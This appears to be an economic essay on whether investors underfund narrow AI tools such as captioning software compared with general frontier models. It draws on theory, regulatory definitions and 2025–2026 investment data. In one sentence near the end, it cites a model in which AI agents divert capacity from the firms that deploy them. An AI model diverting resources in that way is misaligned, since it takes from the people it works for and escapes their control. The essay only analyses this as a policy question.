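# Do Markets Underfund Narrow, Low-Risk AI Tools Relative to General Systems?

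## The question and its terms

Captioning software turns speech into on-screen text, which deaf and hard-of-hearing people use to follow lectures, phone calls and films. It has to do only that one job well. A frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its day, can caption a recording too, but it can also draft a contract, debug a program and describe a photograph. Most private money for AI goes to companies that build general models like these, above all to frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Makers of captioning software and other narrow tools receive far less.

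There is a respectable case that investors put too little money into narrow tools and too much into general systems. Many people who need captions cannot pay much for them, and some who benefit, such as the colleagues of a deaf employee, pay nothing, so a captioning company may earn much less than its product is worth. Meanwhile, developers of frontier models may expose the public to dangers that neither they nor their customers pay for. A commentator in Tech Policy Press made a looser version of this argument, questioning the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at nearly all mental work) and pointing to more modest uses that already help, such as predicting protein structures and scheduling irrigation.

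Investors can answer that the money goes where the value is. One argued in Fortune (2026) that a tool in need of human supervision cannot compete with a product that "completes months of work in a weekend". The writer's firm had led funding rounds worth hundreds of millions of dollars for such products, so the writer had a financial interest in this view. The same writer also said that productivity tools had drawn "vast sums" of capital for more than a year. This counts against the assumption that supervised tools attract little investment, although many of those tools probably run on general models. Neither article offers measurements, and part of the disagreement arises because people use both "narrow" and "underfunded" in several senses.

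### Narrow tools, general-purpose systems and agents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI as AI designed for "only one specific task or a few very similar tasks", such as playing chess or ranking search results. It distinguishes a model, the program that turns inputs into outputs, from a system, which combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window, so that people can use it. A narrow tool is an AI system built and sold for one bounded task, such as captioning speech or reading mammograms. A general-purpose system is an AI model that can do many unrelated tasks, either alone or as the base of other products.

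Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) examined four ways of deciding whether an AI system is general: how many distinct tasks it performs, how well it performs them, how readily it adapts to new ones, and whether it develops abilities nobody trained it for. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission started from something easier to measure, the amount of computation used in training. It presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large amount of data takes roughly that many operations.

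The Commission calls this measure an imperfect proxy and gives an example. A model trained to transcribe speech using 10²⁴ operations exceeds the threshold tenfold and produces text, so it meets both halves of the test. If transcribing is all it can do competently, the Commission still does not count it as general-purpose. A transcription model can therefore be large and expensive but still narrow. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but their reasoning is sound, because the amount of computation used to train a model does not establish the range of tasks it can perform.

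An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe agents by their autonomy, their power to act directly on their surroundings, the complexity of their goals, and their generality. Generality is only one of these four properties, so an agent can be specialized. For example, software that only rebooks cancelled flights, and does so without being asked, is narrow but highly autonomous. The distinction between autonomy and generality matters for tool AI, the proposal to keep people in control of AI by deliberately limiting its autonomy, generality or both.

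### Hard cases

Many products are hard to classify as narrow or general. For example, the maker of a caption app may train no model of its own and instead send the user's audio to a frontier lab's model, then display the text that comes back. The customer can get only captions from the app. The law firm CMS notes that under the EU's AI Act, a system built on a general-purpose model is itself general-purpose if it can serve a variety of purposes, which this app cannot. The lab is responsible for the model and the app maker for the app, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). An app maker that retrains the model takes on a model provider's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

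Such apps are common because general models make them cheap to build. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe progress in computing as a "ladder of generality", on which each rung reduces the effort a programmer needs to get a computer to do something new. They note that large language models have made a translation app relatively trivial to develop, but caution that this ease does not extend to every product. Social media recommendation systems run on increasingly general models, yet their business logic, user interface and other surrounding parts can still come to around a million lines of code.

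The opposite case is a general model that someone has restricted to one job. A hospital might license a frontier model and configure it to summarise discharge letters and refuse everything else. A developer might also fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of that one task. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, would still class the result as general-purpose, because fine-tuning adjusts a working model but keeps the broad internal representation that lets it do other things.

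A developer could try to remove the other abilities, or never train them in. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found obstacles to both. They built an artificial puzzle in which a small neural network had to say whether a string of digits held an odd or even number of ones. The puzzle had four easy versions, each using four digits, and one hard version that combined all sixteen. Of 40 networks trained on the easy and hard versions together, 27 learned the hard one within two billion examples, compared with none of the 40 trained on the hard version alone. Some narrow skills may therefore be out of reach without broader training. The researchers call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and note that nobody needs to train a self-driving car on a library of text, so the result shows that narrow training can fail in this way but gives little indication of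 how often it does.

Michaud and colleagues also had trouble removing skills from trained networks. They deleted the parts that mattered least to the skill they wanted to keep, but an unwanted skill often partly survived or came back after a little retraining. An extra training step that pushed the network to concentrate the wanted skill in fewer parts fixed this in the puzzle networks. When they specialised a small language model in Python programming, deleting parts at random worked about as well, after retraining, as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant. This suggests that the model had no separate part for Python. They did not test whether the pruned language model had lost its other abilities, which is what a buyer worried about safety would most want to know.

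These cases are easier to classify once the purpose is clear. Classification should be based on the product that investors back and customers buy when the question is about funding, and on what the system can still do, or what someone can make it do, when the question is about safety.

| Product | Where an investor's dollar goes | What a safety assessment must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained only to transcribe speech | Narrow tool | The tool and its use |
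| Caption app that calls a general model | Narrow tool, with part of the dollar passing to the model's developer as fees | The app, and whether users can reach the model behind it |
| General model fine-tuned and sold only for captioning | Narrow tool | The use, plus any abilities that survived fine-tuning |
| General assistant that can also caption | General-purpose system | The full range of abilities |
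| Agent that only rebooks flights | Narrow tool | What it can do before a person intervenes |

### Why regulators treat them differently

Wang and colleagues give four reasons why rules written for task-specific AI fit general-purpose AI badly. One is that general models make poor targets for regulation. Systems that score job applicants, borrowers and tenants all inform decisions about people, so they raise similar concerns about fairness and explanation, and legislators can write one set of safeguards for them. A general model may write both children's stories and legal documents. Its uses share only technical features, such as the model's size and training computation, which are weak guides to harm.

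General models are also harder to test. An evaluator can test a tool that reads mammograms by running it on held-back scans with known outcomes and counting the errors, and another evaluator with the same scans should get the same count. A general model has no single intended task, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning. Wang and colleagues consider the link between scores on such tests and performance in real work "often quite tenuous".

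The remaining reasons concern the law itself. General models raise problems that were minor or absent before, including made-up defamatory claims, cloned voices and possible help with biological weapons. Each problem falls under a different body of law with its own experts. Responsibility is also spread along a chain of companies. The developer of a task-specific system usually works closely with the customer and can foresee how the system might do harm, but the developer of a general model often cannot. Courts rarely hold people liable for harm they could not foresee.

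Wang and colleagues make a slightly different distinction from the one that matters for funding. They tie task-specific AI to prediction and to training on examples with known right answers, which describes credit scoring better than live captioning. Their point about testing still applies to captioning, because anyone can compare a caption with what the speaker said, whatever kind of model produced it.

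### What makes a tool low-risk

A narrow tool can still be high-risk, though people who argue for funding narrow tools often treat "narrow" and "low-risk" as equivalent without saying so. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Both depend on who uses a tool, on whom, and with what checks. If transcription software gets a word wrong in the captions of a comedy, a viewer misses a joke, while the same error in a consultation about drug doses could injure a patient. The same software can also be used for surveillance, to transcribe thousands of intercepted phone calls.

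Narrow tools have done badly in medicine. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a narrow tool from the health software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly repeating diagnoses that doctors had already made.

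Narrow tools can also be misused. The research group BISI, in its summary *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), cites the report's figure that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. Some American state and local governments have banned official use of facial recognition, even though it does a single job. Still, fewer things can go wrong with a narrow tool, and there is a better chance of checking them beforehand. A narrow tool is low-risk if, in the setting where people actually use it, serious harm is unlikely and someone can catch the errors.

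### Three claims about underfunding

"Narrow tools are underfunded" can mean that they get a smaller share of investment than general systems, that they get less than would be worthwhile for society, or that general systems take money that narrow tools would otherwise have had. People shift between these claims, though any of them can be true while the others are false.

To establish that narrow tools receive a smaller share of investment, a researcher needs investment data and a consistent rule for classifying companies. The rule matters because reclassifying companies like the maker of the caption app, which runs on a general model, could change the totals considerably. Even a perfect count would not show whether the share is too small, just as lower spending on violins than on cars does not show a shortage of violins.

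Economists use "underfunding" to mean the claim about social worth, which is that another dollar of investment would yield society more than a dollar. Testing this claim requires estimating what unbuilt tools would be worth to everyone they affect. The analysis relies mainly on two quantities. The fixed cost is the cost of developing a product, which does not depend on how many people use it. The captured share is the part of a product's total value that its maker receives as revenue.

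Suppose, with invented figures and leaving out running costs, that a captioning tool for a minority language costs $2 million to develop, and that 10,000 people would each gain $300 from it over its lifetime. The total value is $3 million, so society would come out $1 million ahead. If the developer can collect only $150 from each user, revenue is $1.5 million, the captured share is one half, and the project loses $500,000. No investor backs it. Now suppose that only 5,000 people would use the tool. Its total value falls to $1.5 million, less than it costs, and again no investor backs it, this time for a good reason. Investment data show the same zero in both cases. (One might still want to build the second tool because deaf people have a right to take part in public life, but that is an argument about fairness, and the market has not failed in the economist's sense.)

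Part of the gap between value and revenue can come from externalities, which are benefits or harms that fall on people outside a transaction and so are left out of its price. Examples include the benefit to a colleague who can now talk easily with a deaf co-worker, and the harm to a patient when a hospital buys a bad prediction tool. A spillover is a benefit that other developers get from one developer's work without paying for it, as when a team publishes a collection of transcribed speech and its rivals train on it.

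Spillovers complicate any comparison between narrow and general AI because general systems also benefit narrow tools. Michaud and colleagues made their Python specialist by pruning a language model that Meta had made free to download, and they tentatively found that this took less data than training a small model from scratch. If developers of general models provide such benefits to toolmakers for free, general models may be underfunded too, at least before counting their risks. Showing that narrow tools are underfunded relative to general systems therefore requires comparing the two shortfalls.

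The claim that general systems take money from narrow tools is causal. Economists speak of crowding out when one kind of investment reduces the money, talent or computing power available to another. Good evidence would show a resource moving from narrow tools to general systems, such as a captioning company losing its engineers to a frontier lab's salaries or a venture fund dropping medical tools to buy into a large funding round. It would also have to account for toolmakers whose costs fell because general models improved. A fall in narrow funding during a boom in general funding would not be enough, since investors may have left narrow tools for other reasons. Crowding out can also be harmless if the engineers who move do more valuable work.

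The remedies depend on which claim is true. A push incentive is a subsidy that lowers the cost of development, such as a grant or a tax credit. A pull incentive is a reward for a finished product, such as a prize, a purchase commitment or a period of exclusive sales. The US Orphan Drug Act uses both to encourage orphan drugs, which treat diseases too rare for a developer to expect a normal profit. In the invented example, the tool for 10,000 people would be built if its developer received either a grant of a little over $500,000 or a public broadcaster's promise to pay the same amount for a version that works. The same grant would give the public nothing new if it went to a company that was going to build its tool anyway. Economists call such a project inframarginal, and a small share of total investment does not distinguish it from one that needs the money.

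## What economic theory predicts about funding narrow and general AI

Economists have studied how much a product's profitability can differ from its value to society, and which kinds of product are most underfunded as a result. Not all of their findings suggest that markets underfund narrow AI tools relative to general systems.

### When a firm builds a tool

Let N be the number of people who would use a tool over its lifetime, and v the average value of the tool per user, counting any benefit to the people around that user. Let a be the captured share and F the fixed cost. Leaving out running costs, a firm builds the tool if

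aNv > F

and society gains from it if

Nv − H > F,

where H is the harm to people outside the transaction. The firm may therefore pass over a worthwhile tool, as in the minority-language example, or build a harmful product because other people bear the harm.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 400,000 people would use a captioning tool worth $150 to each of them, for a total value of $60 million. The tool costs $20 million to develop and does no harm, so society would gain $40 million on net. A firm that captures 10% of the value would receive only $6 million, so it would not develop the tool. To break even, it would have to capture a third of the value. It could charge more, but some users would then give up the tool, reducing N.

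Now suppose the firm can build on a new general model for $2 million instead of training its own. Revenue is still $6 million, so the firm builds the tool and makes $4 million, while society gains $58 million. This happens without a government subsidy or any increase in users' wealth. Spending on general AI has made a narrow tool possible, so not every dollar spent on general models is a dollar lost to narrow ones.

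However, the general model also cuts costs for the firm's rivals. At a fixed cost of $2 million, the firm needs to capture only 3.3% of the value to break even. But if imitators would force its price down until it captured 3%, it would receive $1.8 million and lose money, so a firm that foresees this stays out. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) found a milder version of this effect in a model of one AI provider and two competing firms that adapt its system. As computing gets cheaper, consumers and the provider gain, but the two firms' profits may fall.

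### Bigger markets attract more innovation

Firms put more effort into products with more paying customers, which economists call the market-size effect. This effect is hard to measure because good products also create large markets. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Linn avoided this problem by using the ageing of the American baby-boom generation, which changed the demand for different medicines for reasons unrelated to pharmaceutical science. They worked out the ages of each drug category's users, held that pattern fixed, and calculated how the potential market changed as each age group's size and income changed. They then compared these changes with the number of new drugs that US regulators approved.

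A 1% increase in the potential market led to about 4% more new drugs, excluding generics. Actual sales also rose by about 4%, so innovation was roughly proportional to actual market size. Acemoglu and Linn caution that the extra drugs may have been less useful than the others, so the benefit to patients may have risen by less than 4%.

In Acemoglu and Linn's model, research spending on a drug depends on the total income of the people who need it, and if that income is too low, spending is zero. The same could happen to captioning in a language whose speakers are few or poor. The poverty case is more worrying to an economist, because poor users may benefit greatly from a tool they cannot pay much for, whereas a small number of users means a small total benefit. Acemoglu and Linn cite Michael Kremer, who made this argument about malaria.

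The pharmaceutical estimate probably does not carry over directly to software, which has no equivalent of a decade of clinical trials. But the direction of the effect should carry over, and it favours general systems. If a hundred narrow tools like the captioning tool would each cost $20 million to develop separately and bring in $6 million, no firm would build any of them. A general system that could do all hundred jobs would bring in $600 million, so a firm would build it if it cost $500 million. Society would also be better off with the general system, since the separate tools would cost $2 billion for the same benefits. In a case like this, investors are right to prefer the general system because it spreads one fixed cost over many small markets.

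### Markets can push research in the wrong direction

*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) examines whether markets divide research sensibly between competing technologies. In its model, a fixed number of scientists choose between two sectors and go where profits are highest. Profits depend partly on markups, meaning how far a product's price exceeds the cost of producing another unit, but not on harm to outsiders.

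Call narrow AI sector 1 and general AI sector 2, which is an application of the model that Acemoglu did not make himself. Let n be the level of technology in general AI divided by the level in narrow AI. Acemoglu's result for the ratio that is best for society, compared with the ratio that the market produces, is

n(best) / n(market) = [(μ₁/μ₂) × (1 + μ₂)/(1 + μ₁) × (1 − τ₂)/(1 − τ₁)]ᵏ.

Here μ is a sector's markup and τ is its harm to outsiders, measured relative to its contribution to the economy. The exponent k is larger if one technology can easily replace the other, or if past progress in a sector makes further progress there easier.

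If the markup is 10% in narrow AI and 30% in general AI, neither does any harm, and k is 1, the formula gives 0.39, meaning that the socially best ratio of general to narrow technology is 39% of the market's ratio. If k is 2, it is about 16%. Harm from general AI would lower it further. But if the markups were reversed, the market would put too much into narrow AI, so markups and harms must be measured to tell which kind is underfunded. Acemoglu roughly estimated them for industrial automation, health care and energy, and found sizeable distortions in all three, but he did not estimate them for narrow and general AI.

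He does suggest that AI research has one bias, which is that many researchers see matching human performance as the achievement most worth having. This may draw them towards automation and away from tools that help people work. He left this out of his calculations because it is hard to tell a fad from justified enthusiasm. The model also has a fixed number of scientists, so every scientist who joins one sector leaves the other. Crowding out is therefore an assumption of the model, and its results cannot be evidence that crowding out happens.

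Besides markups and harms, competition can distort research funding. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, showed that competing firms put too many resources into the research areas with the highest returns, even when those areas are also the most valuable to society. A simple example explains part of this. Suppose the first firm to solve a problem will earn $100 million, and each firm that tries must spend $10 million and has the same chance of winning. Firms will keep joining until there are ten, at which point their total spending equals the prize. Three firms might have solved the problem almost as quickly, and the other seven could have worked on something else.

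An earlier summary, Tinbergen Institute's *The Direction of Innovation* (2017), describes another cause, which it presents as new to the field. An unsolved problem keeps its value because someone can solve it later, when researchers are less busy. But a firm has no reason to consider that value, since a rival will probably solve the problem if the firm waits, so firms tackle the best problems too soon.

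This fits the popular picture of frontier labs chasing the same goal while useful smaller projects go unfunded. A lab that becomes dominant can also profit greatly by taking customers from its rivals, even if those customers would have been equally happy elsewhere. Investors may therefore pay more for a chance at dominance than the resulting technology is worth to society.

Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus found a bias that could work in the opposite direction. In their abstract, reproduced on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), they write that firms race toward easy projects and also fail to capture the full value of their inventions. In AI, firms may therefore favor building another narrow app on someone else's general model over doing difficult basic research. Bryan and Lemus also concluded that a policy to correct the direction of research must account for inventions that nobody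 has made. Ordinary patents and prizes do not do this and can leave society worse off than having no policy.

### General systems may be underfunded too

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts those industries to develop new products. Electricity and computers are standard examples. In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg argued that markets tend to provide such technologies too little and too late. The developer of a general technology collects only part of the benefit that its improvements bring to the industries that use it. Those industries also make the technology more valuable when they find new uses for it, but they collect only part of that benefit too. Each side therefore invests less than it would if a single owner controlled both.

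In the captioning example, the general model makes possible a tool that leaves society $58 million better off. The toolmaker receives $6 million and spends $2 million on development, so the general model's developer can charge it at most $4 million. Even with complete bargaining power, the developer would receive only about 7% of the gain. Because the toolmaker captures so little of the tool's value, the incentive to build both the tool and the general model is weaker, and both can be underfunded.

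The best-known estimate of how much of the value of their innovations innovators capture is William Nordhaus's figure of about 2.2% for American business in the decades after the Second World War, as reported in NBER's summary of his work, *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004). *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites his finding as around 3%. Nordhaus estimated that innovators initially capture about 7% of the value of an advance, then lose roughly a fifth of their extra profits each year as patents expire and competitors copy them. At that rate, their share falls to about 2.3% after five years, while the public continues to benefit.

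Nordhaus's 3% counts only profits above the normal return on investment, so it is not the captured share in the build-or-not model. A captioning company whose revenue exactly covered its costs, including a normal return for its investors, would count as zero in his measure even though it had built the tool. His figure shows that most of the benefit of innovation goes to the public, but not that 97% of worthwhile projects go unfunded.

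Differences between products also matter more here than the average share captured. If developers of narrow and general AI captured the same small share of the value they created, investors might spend too little on AI overall, but this would give them no reason to favour one kind over the other. According to the NBER summary, the share ranges from almost nothing in weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public, to a large fraction in pharmaceuticals, where patents are strong. Captioning software is probably nearer to weather forecasting if its developer works from published methods that any rival can use.

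Nordhaus also gives a reason to doubt that heavy investment proves a product's worth. In the late 1990s, the value of American technology companies rose by about $6 trillion. He calculated that this increase would make sense if the companies could keep 90% of the value they created. Using his own estimate of the share innovators keep, the increase should have been about $400 billion. Investors can put too much into an extremely valuable technology simply because they overestimate how much of the value their companies will keep.

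### What general AI is worth to its users

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the consumer surplus that Americans get from generative AI, meaning general-purpose AI that produces text and images, such as ChatGPT and Claude. Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. In March 2026 the researchers surveyed about 1,900 American users. They offered each user one of seven sums between $1 and $500, chosen at random, to give up all such tools for a month.

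From the answers, the researchers calculated that the average user would want $124.50 a month. Across 115 million users, that gives a surplus of $172 billion a year. A later survey by the same team, reported in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, raised the total to $183 billion in July 2026. The total rose after March because more people used AI, but the value per user fell slightly.

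These figures are rough because nobody gave anything up, and people do not always do what they tell a survey they would. The median user wanted only about $11, so a minority of enthusiasts account for much of the total. The true average could be higher, because 12% of users refused even $500 and the researchers counted no one's value as more than that.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the surplus with the 2025 worldwide consumer revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which was about $14.2 billion. If the total value is the surplus plus this revenue, the companies captured about 8% of it. That is close to the 10% in the invented captioning example, so developers of general systems may capture no more of their products' value to consumers than a typical toolmaker does. The comparison is approximate because the revenue is worldwide and from an earlier year than the surplus.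 It also excludes sales to businesses, where the captured share could be quite different.

A large surplus does not show that general AI needs more money, either. The survey asked people about losing every AI tool at once, but underfunding depends on what another dollar would add. People would demand a fortune to give up all water, but a city with enough reservoirs should not build another. If a new frontier model is only slightly better than existing ones, most of the $172 billion surplus would exist without it.

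### How general developers and toolmakers share the work

A narrow tool is often built mainly from a general model, so the toolmaker and the model's developer have to agree on how to divide the proceeds. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models this as a bargain between a generalist and a specialist. The two first agree on what share of the revenue each will receive. The generalist then spends money to bring the technology to some level of performance, and the specialist decides whether to spend more on improving it for a particular field. A better final product brings in more revenue for them to share.

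In one example from Laufer and colleagues, revenue equals performance, and the generalist receives 80% of revenue and the specialist 20%. The generalist brings performance to 21 and the specialist raises it to 25, so they receive 20 and 5. The specialist's work adds 4 to their joint revenue but only 0.8 to the specialist's share. The specialist would therefore do the work only if it cost less than 0.8, although the pair would gain at any cost below 4. Giving the specialist a larger share would encourage it to invest but discourage the generalist. Laufer and colleagues found that, under fairly broad conditions, some agreements still leave both willing to invest, partly because the specialist can threaten to walk away.

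When there are many fields, the specialists fall into three groups. Contributors pay to improve the model before selling it. Free-riders sell it as it is, because their share of any extra revenue would not cover the cost of improving it. Abstainers make no agreement, so their fields get no product from the model. If a captioning company free-rides, a user with a strong accent may get captions little better than the general model's, and if it abstains, the user gets no new product.

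The specialist's choice depends on revenue, so if the people who would benefit from an improvement do not pay for it, the specialist may free-ride or abstain even though the improvement is well worth having. A cheap general model would not solve this, because the specialist would still lack a reason to adapt it.

A foundation model may not stay cheap to use. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, studied a developer that sets its fee while expecting a rival to appear later. A toolmaker that works with the developer's model learns how to adapt it, which makes switching less attractive. If this learning is weak, the developer charges a high fee before the rival arrives. If it is strong, the developer starts with a low fee to build up the toolmaker's experience, then earns the money back later, when the toolmaker is reluctant to switch. In some cases, the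 developer responds to a government subsidy for using its model by raising its fee by more than the subsidy. The fixed cost and fees in a toolmaker's business plan therefore depend partly on how frontier labs compete.

### Harm that the developer does not pay for

Bengio and colleagues explain that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms (the term H) are spread over many people, arrive late, or are hard to trace to their source. A company that delays a model for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful competitor.

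Catastrophic risk is an extreme case. Suppose a general system costs $20 billion, creates $100 billion of value and earns its developer $30 billion, for a profit of $10 billion. If the system also has a 1% chance of causing $9 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $90 billion and society has an average net loss of $10 billion. The developer builds the system anyway unless it expects to pay for the damage, and no company could pay $9 trillion.

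Real risks could be larger than this. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million per life that American policymakers use, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each person. The consumer surplus of $172 billion, divided among about 340 million Americans, is roughly $500 each. At the same value per life, that is what it would be worth to avoid a 1 in 20,000 risk of death. If general AI imposed that risk on every American each year, it would cancel the whole surplus. This comparison leaves out what AI is worth to businesses and medical research, and nobody can measure the risk this precisely, but it shows that a probability that looks negligible can change the conclusion.

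Competition might lead companies to risk a catastrophe that would harm them too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and must divide their resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of getting there first but leaves less for safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms makes the race faster and the outcome more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them.

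In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it had joined the race, so it might as well try to win. Suppose that racing costs a firm $10 billion and gives it an even chance of a $100 billion prize, and that its rival's efforts already expose it to an expected loss of $100 billion. If joining does not add to the danger, the firm expects to lose $60 billion by racing and $100 billion by staying out. It therefore races, although both firms would be better off if neither did. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan similarly argues that a disaster that both the United States and China would suffer does not affect either side's decision about whether to go first.

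These models support the view that general AI can attract too much money, but they do not imply that cutting its funding always makes it safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but the effect on danger depends on the number of firms. With few competitors, firms can use extra resources to improve safety as well as speed. Their conclusions also assume that being first brings an enormous reward. If several firms could share the market profitably, they would have less reason to hurry.

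Markets do better with ordinary errors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing companies that use it, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money or customers. Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on preventing such errors than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because its fees do not reflect the full benefit of a safer model. Tsoy deliberately left out catastrophic risks, so the result is reassuring about a caption app's mistakes but does not apply to the danger from an AGI race.

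*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) covers a danger between these two, in which AI agents divert some of the capacity of the firms that use them. In the model, market prices can discourage this diversion, but they are less effective when firms face a common risk. That is a particular concern if many firms rely on the same few general systems.

### When theory predicts underfunding

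Theory predicts that markets will fail to fund a harmless narrow tool when its fixed cost is more than its developer could collect but less than the tool's total value to society. This is most likely for tools that mainly help people with little money, that benefit people other than the buyer, or that rivals can easily copy. General models reduce the problem by lowering fixed costs, some more than others. A general model can replace much of the work of training a captioning system, but it cannot run a clinical trial of a diagnostic tool, and it may not do much to help a company collect recordings of a rarely spoken language.

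The value of a narrow tool also depends on what people would use without it. Suppose a general assistant already gives the 400,000 caption users $140 of the $150 in value that a dedicated tool would provide. The dedicated tool then adds only $10 per person, or $4 million in total, so it would not be worth building for $20 million. It would be worth building at a fixed cost of $2 million, but a firm that captured 10% of the added value would receive only $400,000 and would not build it. This would still be a market failure, but a much smaller one than under the original figures.

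Whether narrow tools or general systems are the better use of money depends heavily on the harm that general systems might do. If the next dollar would produce $2 of benefit in narrow tools and $3 in general systems, but general systems would also cause 50 cents of expected harm, their net benefit would be $2.50. Both would be underfunded, and the dollar would do more good in general systems. If the expected harm were $2.50, general systems would produce a net benefit of only 50 cents, so investors would be spending too much on them and narrow tools would be the better choice. Estimates of catastrophic risk differ by far more than this, so people who agree about everything else can still reach opposite conclusions.

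Even then, less money for general systems would not necessarily mean more for narrow tools. Investors might buy property or government bonds instead, and engineers who leave a frontier lab might not want to work on captions. Toolmakers' costs could also rise. In the worked example, the captioning company can build its tool only because someone has already paid for a general model. A policy that blocked that model would raise the fixed cost back to $20 million, and the company would drop the project.

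## Where investment in AI has gone

Private investors put $344.7 billion into AI companies in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's HAI institute. This figure covers venture capital and other private funding rounds. Acquisitions, minority stakes and stock market listings raise the total to $581.7 billion. But when one company buys another, most of the money goes to the previous owners rather than into new products, so the private investment figure is the better guide to what investors want companies to build.

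### How the money divides

Stanford HAI sorts private investment into 25 focus areas. The largest by far is AI infrastructure, models, research and governance, which drew $143.2 billion in 2025. Medical and healthcare companies raised $11.75 billion, and education technology companies raised $1.44 billion. Accessibility is not one of the 25 areas, so the survey has no figure for captioning or other tools made mainly for disabled people.

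| Focus area | Private investment in 2025 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, models, research and governance | $143.2 billion | 41.6% |
| Data management and processing | $31.6 billion | 9.2% |
| Internet of things (connected devices) | $14.6 billion | 4.2% |
| Medical and healthcare | $11.75 billion | 3.4% |
| Pharmaceutical | $10.6 billion | 3.1% |
| AI agents | $8.0 billion | 2.3% |
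| Legal technology | $3.8 billion | 1.1% |
| Education technology | $1.44 billion | 0.4% |

The top row combines companies that develop models with companies that supply infrastructure such as computing power, which customers may use to run narrow tools, so it does not measure the share that went to general-purpose systems. Stanford HAI treats the figure as a sign of growing investment in the "foundational layers" of AI and warns against reading it as a precise measure of any one activity. General systems can also appear in other rows. Physical Intelligence, which raised $600 million in 2025 to build general-purpose "brains" for robots, would fit just as well under robotics.

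Seventeen of the 25 areas are industries or uses, such as medicine, law, retail and cybersecurity, and they give a rough measure of investment in narrow AI. Together they raised about $86 billion, a quarter of all private AI investment. The total falls to about $71 billion without defence, drones and driverless cars, which few people would call low-risk. Even that is probably too high for low-risk narrow tools, since a company that sells AI to lawyers may offer a broad assistant for any kind of legal work. The figure could also leave out some tools, because the 25 areas add up to only $309 billion and the other $36 billion has no label.

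*Q3 2025 Quantitative Perspectives* (2025), from the private investment tracker PitchBook, comes closer to separating general from narrow AI. It distinguishes "horizontal" AI platforms from "vertical" applications. Investors call a product horizontal if it serves many industries and vertical if it serves one. Platforms raised far more money, although the number of deals for applications was accelerating. But a product can serve many industries without doing many tasks. A captioning company that sells to universities, courts and broadcasters is horizontal in this sense, even though its product does a single job.

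### How Quid builds the figures

Stanford HAI's investment data come from Quid, a data analysis company. According to the appendix to Stanford HAI's survey, Quid starts with more than 8 million company profiles. It takes company and funding data from the commercial database Capital IQ and fills gaps from another, Crunchbase. It searches the companies' descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning", and keeps those that have raised more than $1.5 million over ten years. To help identify focus areas, Quid uses software that groups companies with similarly worded descriptions. A separate search for phrases such as "generative AI" produces the generative AI total, which was $170.9 billion in 2025.

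How a company describes itself therefore affects whether it is counted. A startup that advertises "live speech-to-text" and never mentions AI could be left out of the data, while a payroll company that adds "AI-powered" to its website could be included, along with all the money it has raised. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2026) notes that some misclassification is possible in the same data.

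The $1.5 million minimum also excludes the smallest toolmakers. A small team working on captions for a minority language might never raise that much, and a charity doing the same work would not raise investment. Quid had no amount for 324 of the 5,505 funding events it recorded in 2025. If most of the missing amounts were small, they would change the overall total little, but they could noticeably change the total for a field as small as education technology.

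### Record funding in 2026

Investment grew even faster in 2026. Startups of all kinds raised $510 billion worldwide in the first half of 2026, compared with $440 billion in all of 2025. *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (Riley, 2026) takes these figures from Crunchbase and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received $217 billion, or 43% of the half-year total. In the second quarter, 16 companies raised at least $1 billion each, and seven of them were frontier labs, including DeepSeek and Moonshot in China.

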